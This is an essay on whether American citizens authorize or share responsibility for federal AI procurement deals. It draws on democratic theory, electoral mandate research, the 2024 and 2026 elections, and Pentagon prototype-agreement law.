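Lovett also argues that ignorance weakens authorship even where people have a say. He imagines a graduate choosing between banking and philosophy who knows only that one has something to do with money and the other with books. She makes a choice, but it is less her own than if she had known what the work was like. He thinks the same is true of voters, and that the less they know, the weaker their authorship.

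Lovett cites discouraging evidence about how well informed voters are. In 1979, fewer than a third of Americans could correctly say that President Carter wanted to cut defense spending. The political scientist Larry Bartels estimated how people would have voted in presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been fully informed. On average, their actual probability of voting for a given candidate differed from the fully informed probability by about ten percentage points. If they had voted at random, the difference would have been twenty points.

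More public debate about AI would not necessarily fix this. Lovett describes a televised debate in 2000 in which George W. Bush and Al Gore argued over whether to let people invest their Social Security contributions in the stock market. About 70% of the public had supported the idea, but afterward almost all of Gore's strongest supporters who learned that he opposed it came to oppose it too. Lovett thinks that when people bend the evidence to suit their party, they lose some of the independence that authorship requires. If party leaders began to fight over AI contracts, many voters would probably take their side's position, and their agreement with a contract would then be weaker evidence that it was their own.

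In *Democratic Failures and the Ethics of Democracy*, Lovett goes further and calls the United States a failed democracy by the standards of equality and self-rule. He argues that elected officials favor their supporters, that wealthy people and corporations have the most influence, and that most voters follow their party identification rather than trying to bring about particular policies.

If Americans author hardly any of what their government does, farm subsidies and highway contracts are no more theirs than the defense awards are. A critic who objects to the AI deals on this ground would have to explain why the lack of authorship matters more for AI, perhaps because the stakes are higher or mistakes would be harder to undo. Lovett himself suggests handing some areas of policy to nonpartisan experts. If citizens already have little self-rule, they do not lose much of it when experts decide.

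### Accessories

Beerbohm's *In Our Name* holds that citizens can be complicit in a policy without having intended anything about it. People who deliberately act together to bring about an injustice are coprincipals in it. More often, citizens choose a representative who then acts unjustly. They are accessories because they sponsored his use of power by putting him in office.

A citizen who voted against the representative can also be an accessory, because she supports the institutions he works in and benefits from them. Beerbohm thinks she could still be an accessory if she stayed home on election day, because doing nothing to reform unjust institutions is another way of becoming one. She ought to work out principles of justice for herself, test them against arguments she disagrees with, and protest or otherwise try to offset the injustices she sees.

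Hardly anyone outside the government could be a coprincipal in the AI deals, since that requires acting with others to bring them about. But the man who voted based on grocery prices could be an accessory, and so could his neighbor who voted the other way. A woman who lends a burglar her ladder is partly to blame for the burglary even though she didn't authorize it. Similarly, the argument that citizens are responsible for the deals can rest on their being accessories, without claiming that they authorized the deals.

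This route is limited because people can be accessories only to a wrong. A federal office that pays a dollar for a chatbot nobody uses has not done anyone an injustice. If a military AI agent targeted a wedding party because officials had skipped the testing, that would be a serious injustice. Even then, blaming a voter who could not have foreseen it seems harsh. Stilz and Parrish ask only that she help repair the wrong, but an accessory in Beerbohm's sense shares in it.

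### Citizenship as a collective act

Pasternak also connects citizens to policies they never intended, but without blaming most of them. In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, she treats citizenship as a massive collective action. She draws on the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who holds that people take part in a collective act if they intend to do their part in it, whether or not they share its goal or affect the result. In one of Pasternak's examples, a pacifist scientist works in a laboratory funded by the Ministry of Defense. The scientist is an "inclusive author" of the state's military actions, meaning she can truly say "we did this".

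Citizens take part by obeying the law, paying taxes and voting. Collins explains in *Avia Pasternak, Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* that their participation must be knowing and genuine. If someone stays in her state only because leaving would be too burdensome, and would stop taking part if she could, she does not have to pay for its wrongs on this ground.

Most citizens take part in running the state, knowing that it sets its own policies, including some they will hate. Schwenkenbecher's *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* illustrates how far this goes with Spain in 2003, when more than 90% of Spaniards opposed their government's decision to join the war in Iraq. On Pasternak's theory, Spain could still charge them for compensation. If opposition on that scale does not exempt citizens, neither does a poll in which most Americans ask for slower AI development.

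According to Collins, however, Pasternak would rather charge the people who are to blame or, in some cases, those who benefited. She splits the cost equally among genuine participants only when these and a few other options are unavailable. She thinks it is rarely feasible to single out the beneficiaries of a state's wrongs. It might be easier after a harmful AI contract, because the government knows whom it paid.

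Schwenkenbecher doubts that ordinary citizens take part as knowingly as the theory requires. A man might never vote, have his taxes withheld by his employer, and refrain from shoplifting because he would be mortified if his neighbors found out. He obeys the law, but he may never think of this as doing his part in anything. Kutz requires some reflective awareness of how one's part contributes to the whole, while Pasternak says that people need not be continuously aware of it. Schwenkenbecher asks how much awareness is enough. If very little is enough, it is doubtful that the man is participating intentionally at all, but if a lot is required, many citizens don't count as participants.

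She also worries that someone who feels alienated from the state because of a conspiracy theory may not count as a genuine participant. A man who believes that chatbots have secretly replaced Congress might then owe nothing for a failed AI contract, while his better-informed sister would have to pay. Schwenkenbecher suggests that alienation should count only if people have taken reasonable care over their beliefs.

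Against an earlier version of the theory, Steinhoff argues that taking part in a group is different from taking part in everything it does. He imagines a corporation with a private army that lets people all over the world join and elect its chief executive. Two women in Sudan join to vote for the least bad candidate, who wins and has the army invade Liberia. Steinhoff finds it absurd to call the women authors of the invasion. Pasternak could answer that the women joined only to limit the harm, while most citizens want their state to function. But that answer gives a reason to treat citizens as supporters of the state without yet connecting them to each of its acts.

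Pasternak tries to make the connection by comparing collective action to a gamble, in which people who act with others give up full control over the outcome and so accept a share of whatever follows. Collins replies that people usually act together to gain control over things they could not affect alone. If officials then escape that control, it is not obvious that everyone else accepted the result in advance. This objection has some force when a few officials settled a deal among themselves, but less when a deal is renewed after the public has had a year to complain about it.

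### Whether citizens belong to the state that acts

Pasternak assumes that citizens are members of the state, but in Lawford-Smith's view the state consists only of the branches of government and the people who work for it, roughly 300,000 people in Australia. She argues that a state can be morally responsible only if it can form judgments, keep them consistent over time and choose between options for moral reasons. A whole citizenry cannot do this. If it decides everything by majority vote, its decisions will not stay consistent, and if its members merely intend to do their part, they are too loosely connected to make moral choices together. So when a democratic state acts, its ordinary citizens are not among those acting.

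Pasternak replies that a group agent can have a core and a periphery. Officials at the core make the decisions and keep them coherent. Citizens on the periphery belong to the group because they sustain it and must follow its rules. She also points out that Lawford-Smith counts a post office clerk as part of the state, although the clerk has no more say in foreign policy than any other voter. Lawford-Smith answers that the clerk chose her job, while few people chose their citizenship. But many people identify with a country they could not easily leave and feel ashamed when it behaves badly, which Pasternak takes as a sign that they are members.

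Asking who controls a decision is a more useful way to apply the dispute to particular cases. Collins and Lawford-Smith, in *We the People*, compare the state to a reading group, which controls its reading because the whole group lists possible books and then picks one. They ask whether voters and officials together set the state's options and together choose among them. One of the two philosophers thinks that voters in a liberal democracy are usually part of the state, and the other thinks that they usually are not. They agree that this depends partly on how much discretion officials have, and that Swiss voters are part of the state.

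Officials had wide discretion over the AI deals. CDAO decided that the Pentagon should look into AI agents and picked the companies, and GSA negotiated its own terms. Voters did not write the list or choose from it. Someone could think that American voters are part of the state when it goes to war after months of public argument, and still doubt that they were part of it in these deals.

Citizens might take part in government policy by voting. Collins and Lawford-Smith's *Responsibility for States' Actions* describes two views of what voters do when they elect a government. On one view, they hand the work of setting goals to officeholders and so don't do it themselves. On the other, delegating is a way of doing that work, because officeholders remain answerable through petitions, protests and the next election. The second view is more convincing for decisions that people can see, since voters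 cannot hold officials to account for choices they don't know about.

Even if Lawford-Smith is right about membership, citizens may have authorized the state from outside, as a client authorizes a law firm without joining it. Collins and Lawford-Smith accept that authorization, like the ability to help, is one of several possible grounds for a duty to repair harm even without being culpable for it. So her argument counts against the idea that citizens themselves did what the state did, but not against Stilz's theory.

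### Deals that most citizens have never heard of

Lovett and Zuehl hold that nobody can be an author of a policy she has never heard of, because she cannot aim at something she has no idea of. This is true even if she could have looked it up. Lovett imagines a graduate choosing between two careers who studies both thoroughly and then, just before the deadline, takes a pill that erases everything she learned. She chose to be ignorant, but her career choice is still less autonomous than it could have been. So a citizen who scrolled past GSA's announcement is no more an author of the deal than one who never saw it. This does not reward her inattention, because in their view authorship is a good thing and she has missed out on it.

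Beerbohm is less forgiving and counts ignorance among the ways people become accessories, since those who do not look may fail to notice injustices they could have opposed. That seems fair for deals that an agency has publicly announced, but less fair for the defense awards, because even a diligent citizen could not have found out which missions the agents would serve.

According to Pasternak, citizens are inclusive authors even of policies they do not know about, unless the state has deceived them about the kind of project they are taking part in. She distinguishes shallow secrets from deep ones, which hide activities that citizens would not recognize as part of the common project. Schwenkenbecher compares deep secrets to Stanley Milgram's psychology experiments, whose participants believed they were helping with research on learning while Milgram was studying their obedience. Everyone knows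 that the Pentagon has programs it does not describe, so the undisclosed missions are probably a shallow secret, and citizens would owe their share if something went wrong. They would not owe it if the agents turned out to be compiling files on American journalists, because that secret would be deep.

On Lawford-Smith's theory, what citizens have heard about a policy doesn't affect whether they belong to the state that made it. A woman who read everything about the defense awards and supported them would still not belong to the state. The officials who signed the awards do belong to it, and so does a post office clerk who has never heard of them. If the awards were wrong, the clerk would have a very small share of the blame.

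## What elections authorize on issues voters hardly discuss

The officials at CDAO and GSA who settled the AI deals were not elected, but they answer to a president. People who treat these officials' decisions as the public's usually point out that voters chose him in November 2024. A president may go further and claim an electoral mandate, meaning that voters chose him because of his policies and so approved in advance what he goes on to do. If that were true of AI, the deals would have something close to specific authorization, and it would matter less that so few people discussed them afterward.

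### The mandate claim

Robert Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, treats most such claims as a myth. In the first of the two lectures, which became his article "Myth of the Presidential Mandate" (1990), he breaks the claim into four steps:

1. An election gives the winner constitutional and legal authority.
2. It also shows whom the largest group of voters wanted as president.
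3. It further shows that a clear majority preferred the winner because of his policies and want him to pursue them.
4. So when the president and Congress disagree about policy, the president should prevail.

Dahl accepts the first two steps but thinks the third, on which the fourth depends, is often false. A ballot doesn't record a voter's reasons, and people may vote for the winner because they dislike his opponent or have a lifelong loyalty to his party.

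Surveys can reveal voters' reasons, but Dahl finds that they rarely support what presidents say. He relies on *Interpreting Elections*, a 1983 book by the political scientist Stanley Kelley. Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972 both won landslides, and large majorities of the voters who cared about the issues supported some of their major policies. But no more than 21% of respondents cited any one of these policies as a reason to like the winner or his party.

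Andrew Jackson had a better case for claiming a mandate. In 1832 he vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Bank of the United States, and the bank became the main issue in that year's election. When he won, even his opponents privately saw the result as something like popular approval of the veto. Dahl still thinks that nobody could have had adequate evidence for a mandate, because scientific surveys did not exist. But voters at least knew that the bank was at stake.

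Kelley also includes in the theory of mandates a rule that, except in emergencies, governments should not make major policy innovations unless voters have had a chance to consider them in an election. This rule makes the theory harder to use in defense of the AI deals. An office chatbot is hardly a major policy innovation, but AI agents for military missions may be one, and voters had no chance to consider the defense awards in the 2024 election.

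Dahl still holds that an election gives a president and members of Congress the authority and opportunity to try to get their policies adopted by constitutional means. That meets Stilz's standard, which requires that citizens have a democratic vote but not that the vote endorse each policy. It does not show that voters specifically authorized a contract.

### How a majority can elect positions it rejects

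Even if everyone voted purely on policy, the winner's policies might not have majority support. The Ostrogorski paradox, named after the political scientist Moisei Ostrogorski, occurs when voters choose the candidate they agree with on more issues, but the winner holds the minority position on those issues. *Voting paradoxes and referenda* gives an example from Hans Daudt and Douglas Rae with two parties, three issues and four groups of voters. Suppose the issues are prices, immigration and AI. Each cell in the table shows which party the group agrees with on that issue.

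| Group | Share of voters | Prices | Immigration | AI | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | X | X | Y | X |
| B | 20% | X | Y | X | X |
| C | 20% | Y | X | X | X |
| D | 40% | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Share agreeing with X | | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% vote for X |

Groups A, B and C each agree with Party X on two issues out of three, so they vote for it, and it wins with 60%. But on prices, only groups A and B agree with it. They make up 40% of voters, and the other 60% prefer Party Y's position. Party X's positions on immigration and AI also have only 40% support. Party X could fairly say that it won comfortably, but not that most voters wanted any of its three policies.

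The result can be more lopsided if people care about some issues more than others. In *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, Drutman describes another example from Rae and Daudt. Groups A, B and C each agree with Party X on only one issue, but vote for it because they care most about that issue. Party X still gets 60% of the vote, although on each issue 80% of voters side with its rival.

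The full paradox is probably rare. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* puts the chance of its strict form at under 2% in large electorates when there are three issues. But a winning party's claim to a mandate on AI fails if most voters reject its position on AI, and that can happen without any paradox. For example, most voters may agree with the party on prices and immigration but disagree with it on AI.

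When voters give AI almost no weight, the election result contains almost no information about their views on it. Suppose that group B gives prices six points, immigration three and AI one, and votes for the party with more points. It agrees with Party X on prices and AI, so Party X wins its vote by seven points to three. If group B changed its mind about AI, Party X would still win its vote by six to four. Suppose also that group C does the same with immigration and prices swapped, and that groups A and D give AI one point too. Party X then gets 60% whether every voter supports its AI policy or every voter opposes it, so nobody could tell from the result alone which was the case.

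### AI in the 2024 campaign

AI played a small part in the 2024 presidential election. In the only televised debate between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, Harris mentioned AI in passing, as a race the United States should win. Economic issues mattered much more to the outcome, and CBS News (2026) credits them with helping Trump win.

The best evidence for a mandate is the Republican platform of July 2024. The party promised to repeal President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which it called dangerous and blamed for hindering innovation. Biden's order required, among other things, that developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. Republicans said they would instead support AI development based on free speech and human flourishing. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

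Trump made this promise publicly and in specific terms, and he kept it quickly. Anyone who read the platform could also have guessed that his administration would be friendly to AI companies. That matters somewhat under Kelley's rule, because voters had a chance to consider the general direction of policy, even if few did.

But notice is weaker than a mandate. The platform opened with a list of twenty promises, and none mentioned AI. Trump won 49.8% of the popular vote, and Dahl denied that John F. Kennedy could claim a mandate with a similar share. Even a majority would have given Trump a mandate on AI only if those voters had preferred him partly because of what he said about it, and there is little sign that many did.

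The promise also covers less than its defenders need it to, because repealing a rule about what developers must report is different from hiring those developers to build agents for the Pentagon. Executive Order 14409, which includes government testing and early access to models, fits the promise even less. Early access is voluntary, unlike the reporting rule in Biden's order, but a voter who wanted the government to leave AI companies alone might not have wanted either.

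### Policy when few people are watching

Elections might still give citizens some control over obscure policies if politicians generally follow public opinion. Research on the United States suggests that politicians there follow it imperfectly, and less closely on issues that get little attention.

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), studied 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, education and health care, across all 50 states. Few polls are large enough to measure opinion in a small state, so Lax and Phillips estimated it by combining national surveys with information about each state's population. States were more likely to adopt a policy the more popular it was there, but state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. Both can be true because a rise in support from 40% to 70% can make a law much more likely without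 making it certain. Policy matched majority opinion more often on issues that drew more public attention.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a bleaker conclusion about national policy in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favored a particular policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. On their own, the preferences of middle-income people partly predicted the outcome. But they had almost no effect once Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of organized interest groups and people at the 90th percentile of income.

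One critic, Omar Bashir, used simulations in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) to argue that the statistical method tends to miss influence that middle-income citizens have. Other critics, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that rich and middle-income citizens agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only about 53% of the time.

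The second reply is reassuring about what ordinary Americans get, but less reassuring about whether they authorize it. If the government does what the rich want and middle-income people happen to want the same thing, they are like Lovett and Zuehl's couple whose neighbor had their house painted, because they get what they wanted without being its authors. Bashir's reply is more helpful for defending authorship because it concerns influence itself.

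All of these studies probably overstate how closely obscure policies match public opinion. Researchers can compare the two only on subjects pollsters have asked about, and few pollsters ask about the terms of a software catalog.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Many people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but voters seldom notice the rules. Political parties largely stayed out of the issue, and organized managers usually got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributes this more to managers' capacity for lobbying and legislators' deference to them than to campaign donations. Managers have less of an advantage on subjects that make voters angry, such as executive pay.

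The history of Executive Order 14409 fits this pattern fairly well. AI companies know more about their models than almost any official, and the administration dropped a stricter version of the order after they complained. But the administration had come to office promising lighter regulation, so it may have needed little persuading. The defense awards are harder to judge because an army can want new technology without being lobbied, even though companies had an obvious interest in winning the awards.

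### Fear of the next election

So far this section has treated the vote as a message that citizens send before the government acts, but the prospect of a future vote can also influence what the government does. Jane Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003) distinguishes promissory representation, in which candidates make promises and voters later check whether they kept them, from anticipatory representation, in which politicians try to please the voters they will face at the next election. A mayor who said nothing about buses in her campaign still has a reason to redraw the bus routes well if she expects angry passengers to vote against her.

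Officials' anticipation of how voters would react is a better defense of the AI deals than a mandate is, because it does not require anyone to have thought about AI in 2024. An issue that nobody discusses today can suddenly matter to voters if something goes wrong, and officials who buy AI agents for the military surely know that a fatal error would lead the news. Such anticipation also supports the view, described by Collins and Lawford-Smith, that voters take part in governing through officeholders who remain answerable to them.

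Fear of losing elections is a limited check on officials, though. The Constitution bars Trump from winning a third term, so any electoral pressure on him has to come through his party or his successor. Officials also have no electoral reason to be careful if they don't expect voters to find out, and if they worry that voters might, they may try to avoid punishment by revealing less. And a government that avoids disasters because it fears voters may not be doing what voters want, just as the mayor may run the buses on time along routes that most residents would never have chosen.

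### AI in the 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026, were the first national vote after the defense awards, the first agreement with OpenAI and the executive order, so voters could in principle have punished the president's party for all of them. Democrats won control of Congress.

AI mattered to voters by then, but much less than several other issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from October 8 to 12, in which 85% named the economy among the most important issues in their vote, 69% named health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

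The two figures probably differ because they come from different questions. A voter can consider AI important and still choose a candidate based on the price of gas. Dahl's third step concerns the reasons for a vote, so the 1% is more relevant to a mandate. Other surveys also suggest that AI is the deciding issue for few voters. About 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

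The election therefore gives Democrats no mandate to cancel the AI deals, and Trump had none from the previous election to make them. Many people were voting on the president. A month before the election, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of registered voters saw their choice as a vote against him.

Data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI models, were the exception to this lack of attention. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported building them in their area, while 8% liked such officials. Local ballots across the country included 41 measures that affected data centers, and the side opposed to development won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them.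 The remaining measure was a proposed review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota, which voters turned down.

These measures avoid the problem in the Ostrogorski table because voters decide one issue separately from the rest of the bundle. If Americans had voted separately on the defense awards, the result would have been good evidence of whether they specifically authorized them. The data center votes can't substitute for such a vote, because residents were worried about electricity bills, water and the environment. A town can refuse a data center while its residents are happy for federal clerks to use a chatbot that runs elsewhere.

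The AI industry also spent heavily on the election through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts their spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of it came from two networks. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

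The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, who had helped write a state AI law, ran. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina's Senate race, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

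Outside such races, voters heard less from the networks than their total spending suggests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the election that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent in competitive races backed losing candidates.

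This record supports Culpepper's view that business does better in quiet politics than in noisy politics. The industry complained about an executive order that hardly any voters were following, and a change in its favor followed. The millions it spent on a Senate race gave the other side a nickname to use. Two cases prove little, and Graham might have lost anyway in a bad year for Republicans. But both networks were fighting over how to regulate AI companies, not over what the government should buy from them. OpenAI and Anthropic were on opposite sides of that fight, and both had won defense awards in 2025. Even a voter who followed the campaign closely would have had little chance to choose between candidates based on the AI deals.

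Some evidence suggests that politicians anticipated voters' anger about data centers. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser whom Mills quotes, took this as a sign of growing public resistance, though he had not seen the governors' private polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the shift did not guarantee a win, but it is the behavior Mansbridge describes.

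Nothing similar seems to have happened with the federal deals. GSA's second agreement with OpenAI was due to start about a month before the election, although an administration that feared voters would punish it for buying chatbots could have waited until December. People can see a data center from the road and may blame it for their electricity bills, but most will never come across a purchasing agreement. The defense awards are even harder to notice because their missions are undisclosed. Officials who anticipate voters' reactions have a reason to prevent failures that would reach the news, but much less reason to ask whether voters want the agents at all.

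## From Congress and the president to a signed AI contract

Voters who never thought about the AI deals may still have authorized them through Congress, because their representatives can authorize specific deals. If members of Congress approved the deals, or knowingly left them to officials, it would matter less that AI hardly featured in the 2024 campaign.

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI show how much of a deal Congress actually decides. A purchase like these can go through seven legal steps:

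| Step | Who decides | What the public sees | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizing statute | Congress and the president | The full text | Anyone, by lobbying and voting |
| Appropriation | Congress and the president | The amount in each account | Anyone, by lobbying and voting |
| Presidential direction | The president | Executive orders, but not classified memos | Congress, and people whom an order injures |
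| Solicitation | CDAO | The invitation to companies | Companies that want to compete |
| Award | Contracting officials at CDAO | A short notice | Losing companies, on narrow grounds |
| Order for work | CDAO and the company | Some amounts and dates | Almost nobody outside the agreement |
| Follow-on production | Senior Pentagon officials | Whatever the Pentagon announces | Rival companies, on narrow grounds |

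Ordinary citizens have almost no formal way to object once Congress has passed the law and the budget. The Supreme Court has held since 1923 that paying federal taxes does not by itself entitle someone to sue over how the government spends them, with a narrow exception for spending on religion. Citizens can complain to their representatives about a contract award, but only if they know about it.

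### A statute for prototypes

All four deals are other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. A standard federal contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets terms on pricing, accounting, data ownership and much else. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, explains in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that officials can instead negotiate these agreements from a "blank sheet of paper". The aim is to attract companies that would otherwise avoid the Pentagon. For example, a software firm may have a better product than any defense contractor but not want to rebuild its accounting system to sell it.

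The power to make these agreements for prototypes comes from section 4022 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. The section lets a few named officials use this power, along with any other official the defense secretary designates. Under the statute, a prototype can be "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes" as well as the first working model of something new. Adapting an existing chatbot to plan supply convoys could qualify.

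A project must also meet one of four conditions. The easiest for an AI company to meet is that a "nontraditional defense contractor" takes a significant part in the project. Even a large company can qualify as one if it has not recently worked under the government's full cost accounting standards, and GAO counts Microsoft as nontraditional. Otherwise, all the significant participants must be small businesses or nontraditional contractors, someone other than the federal government must pay at least a third of the cost, or a senior official must find that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

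GAO found that the Pentagon's obligations under these agreements, meaning its legal commitments to pay, rose about tenfold, from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. Prototypes accounted for over $16 billion of the 2024 total and production agreements for $2 billion.

GAO also found that the Pentagon doesn't know how many prototypes led to production. The Pentagon tracks production under other transaction agreements, but it has no systematic way to track standard contracts that grew out of prototypes. This gap is important because 10 of the 18 weapon systems GAO examined were due to switch to standard contracts. Officials told GAO that standard contracts give them a better view of a company's costs and make overpayment less likely. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendation to start tracking these contracts, but GAO still listed it as open in January 2026.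 Members of Congress therefore cannot get a full answer from the Pentagon about what happens after the prototype stage.

### Money in a lump sum

The Department of Defense's award notices show that the first payments came from its fiscal 2025 funds for research, development, testing and evaluation. Congress provides this money in large accounts, some holding tens of billions of dollars. The department describes its plans for the money in a budget request, and congressional committees respond with their own reports and tables. These documents carry political weight, but they bind the department only if Congress writes them into law. In March 2025, four months before CDAO announced the awards, Congress funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year through a continuing resolution, which largely extends earlier funding.

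Courts rarely review how an agency divides a lump sum. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Lincoln v. Vigil. The Indian Health Service had used part of its appropriation to run a program for Native American children with disabilities in the Southwest. In 1985 it ended the program and moved the resources to a nationwide effort. The Court held that this choice was "committed to agency discretion by law" (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). Families who had relied on the program could not challenge the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that usually lets people sue over arbitrary agency decisions. The agency also did not have to ask for public comments first.

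Courts usually presume that someone hurt by an agency's arbitrary decision can sue unless Congress has ruled it out, but they presume that she can't when the agency is dividing a lump sum. Lawrence (2024), in *Second-Class Administrative Law*, objects to this reversal and complains that nobody has clearly defined which spending decisions it covers.

The case still leaves limits on how agencies spend money. The Pentagon could not use research money to build a golf course. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* that Congress can also attach conditions to the money, and that an agency breaks the law if it violates them. Congress could, for example, forbid the Pentagon to spend any of its research funds on AI agents that choose targets.

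Without a condition like that, an appropriation is weak evidence that Congress approved a particular AI deal. A mother who gives her son $100 for school supplies can't object when he buys highlighters, but she didn't choose them. Similarly, members of Congress who voted for the research accounts agreed to pay for military research, but they didn't choose AI agents over better batteries.

### Directions from the White House

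President Trump signed several executive orders on AI in 2025, and they open with the same standard formula as Executive Order 14409. The formula names no particular statute, so a citizen cannot tell from it which law the president is using. For civilian purchasing, presidents have usually relied on a 1949 law that lets them set policies for economical and efficient procurement.

Two of the orders came early enough to influence the defense awards. In January 2025 the president told officials to clear away rules that slowed AI innovation and to write an action plan within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *U.S. Ditches AI Rules to Stay Ahead in Tech Race* (2025). In April he told the Pentagon, among other things, to prefer other transaction agreements, which the defense secretary had made the default for certain software projects in March. These directions help explain why CDAO used these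 agreements for the AI awards. They give an elected president some part in choosing the method, but they don't show that he chose the companies or decided what the agents would do.

Three more orders followed on July 23, 2025, nine days after CDAO's announcement. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists them as covering "woke AI" in the federal government, permits for data centers, and exports of American AI technology. Only the first is mainly about what agencies buy. It requires the large language models that agencies buy, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, though it allows exceptions for national security systems. The White House action plan released the same day included a similar condition for frontier models, as Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) notes. In December the president signed another order, aimed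 at state AI laws.

The White House budget office turns such orders into instructions for agencies. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it. In the memorandum on buying, the office requires contract terms that bar companies from training their commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent, and it instructs agencies to avoid depending on one seller. In December 2025 it issued a third memorandum on how to carry out the order on "woke AI".

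The April memoranda rest partly on two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. In the second, Congress told the budget office to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data. So Congress specifically considered AI purchasing in a law that applies to civilian purchases like GSA's chatbot agreements. But the April memoranda exclude national security systems, and the one on buying applied only to solicitations issued from that autumn onward. Because of these limits, the buying memorandum is a poor guide to what Congress wanted from the defense awards.

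Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on early government access to new models, relies even more heavily on the president's own authority. TechTarget describes it as a shift from stepping back from AI oversight to expanding it. The president made this change without a new statute, which is easier to defend because the access is voluntary. An agency generally needs a law to force a company to hand over a model, but it can accept one that the company offers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, after consulting other officials. The order's closing provisions in the Federal Register give nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court. If the agencies carried it out badly or not at all, citizens would have to rely on Congress or the next election.

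### Four awards of $200 million

The statute on prototypes requires more senior approval as a project gets more expensive. These are the current rules for most of the Pentagon, including CDAO:

| Expected cost of one prototype agreement, with all options | Approval | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | No special written finding based on cost | None |
| Over $100 million, up to $500 million | Head of the contracting office | None |
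| Over $500 million | Senior procurement executive | At least 30 days before |

An agreement expected to reach its $200 million ceiling falls in the middle row. The head of the contracting office would have to find in writing that using this kind of agreement was essential to the project's success, but nobody would have to tell Congress. The four ceilings total $800 million. A single agreement of that size would have required a finding that it was essential to critical national security objectives, and the defense committees in Congress would have received a month's notice.

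Suppose a couple go abroad and tell their house sitter to call before she spends more than $500 on any one thing. If she makes four purchases of $200 each, she doesn't have to call, and they will find out when they get home. The rule for agencies also applies to each agreement separately, so Congress can miss a large commitment if an agency builds it out of medium-sized ones. The house sitter would be cheating if she split one purchase into four to avoid the call, but there is no need to suspect the Pentagon of a trick, since it is natural to have four agreements when four companies are building separate prototypes.

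Congress did provide for some checks after the award. An agreement that provides for payments of more than $5 million must usually let GAO examine the company's records for up to three years after the final payment. There are exceptions for companies that have not recently accepted government audits. The head of the contracting office can also waive the requirement in the public interest, but must explain the waiver to Congress first.

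### Competition without the usual protests

Agencies must hold full and open competitions for most standard contracts unless a listed exception applies. For prototype agreements, they must use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable". HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the procurement record for OpenAI's agreement, lists the agreement as competed after a general invitation to companies, but gives the number of bidders as "not applicable". Anthropic's record, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, has the same entries, so readers can't tell from either record how many companies competed.

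Losing bidders also have fewer rights under other transaction agreements. A company that loses a bid for an ordinary federal contract can file a protest with GAO, which usually puts the contract on hold until GAO decides, within 100 days. For other transaction agreements, GAO generally won't review who won, only whether the agency was entitled to use one.

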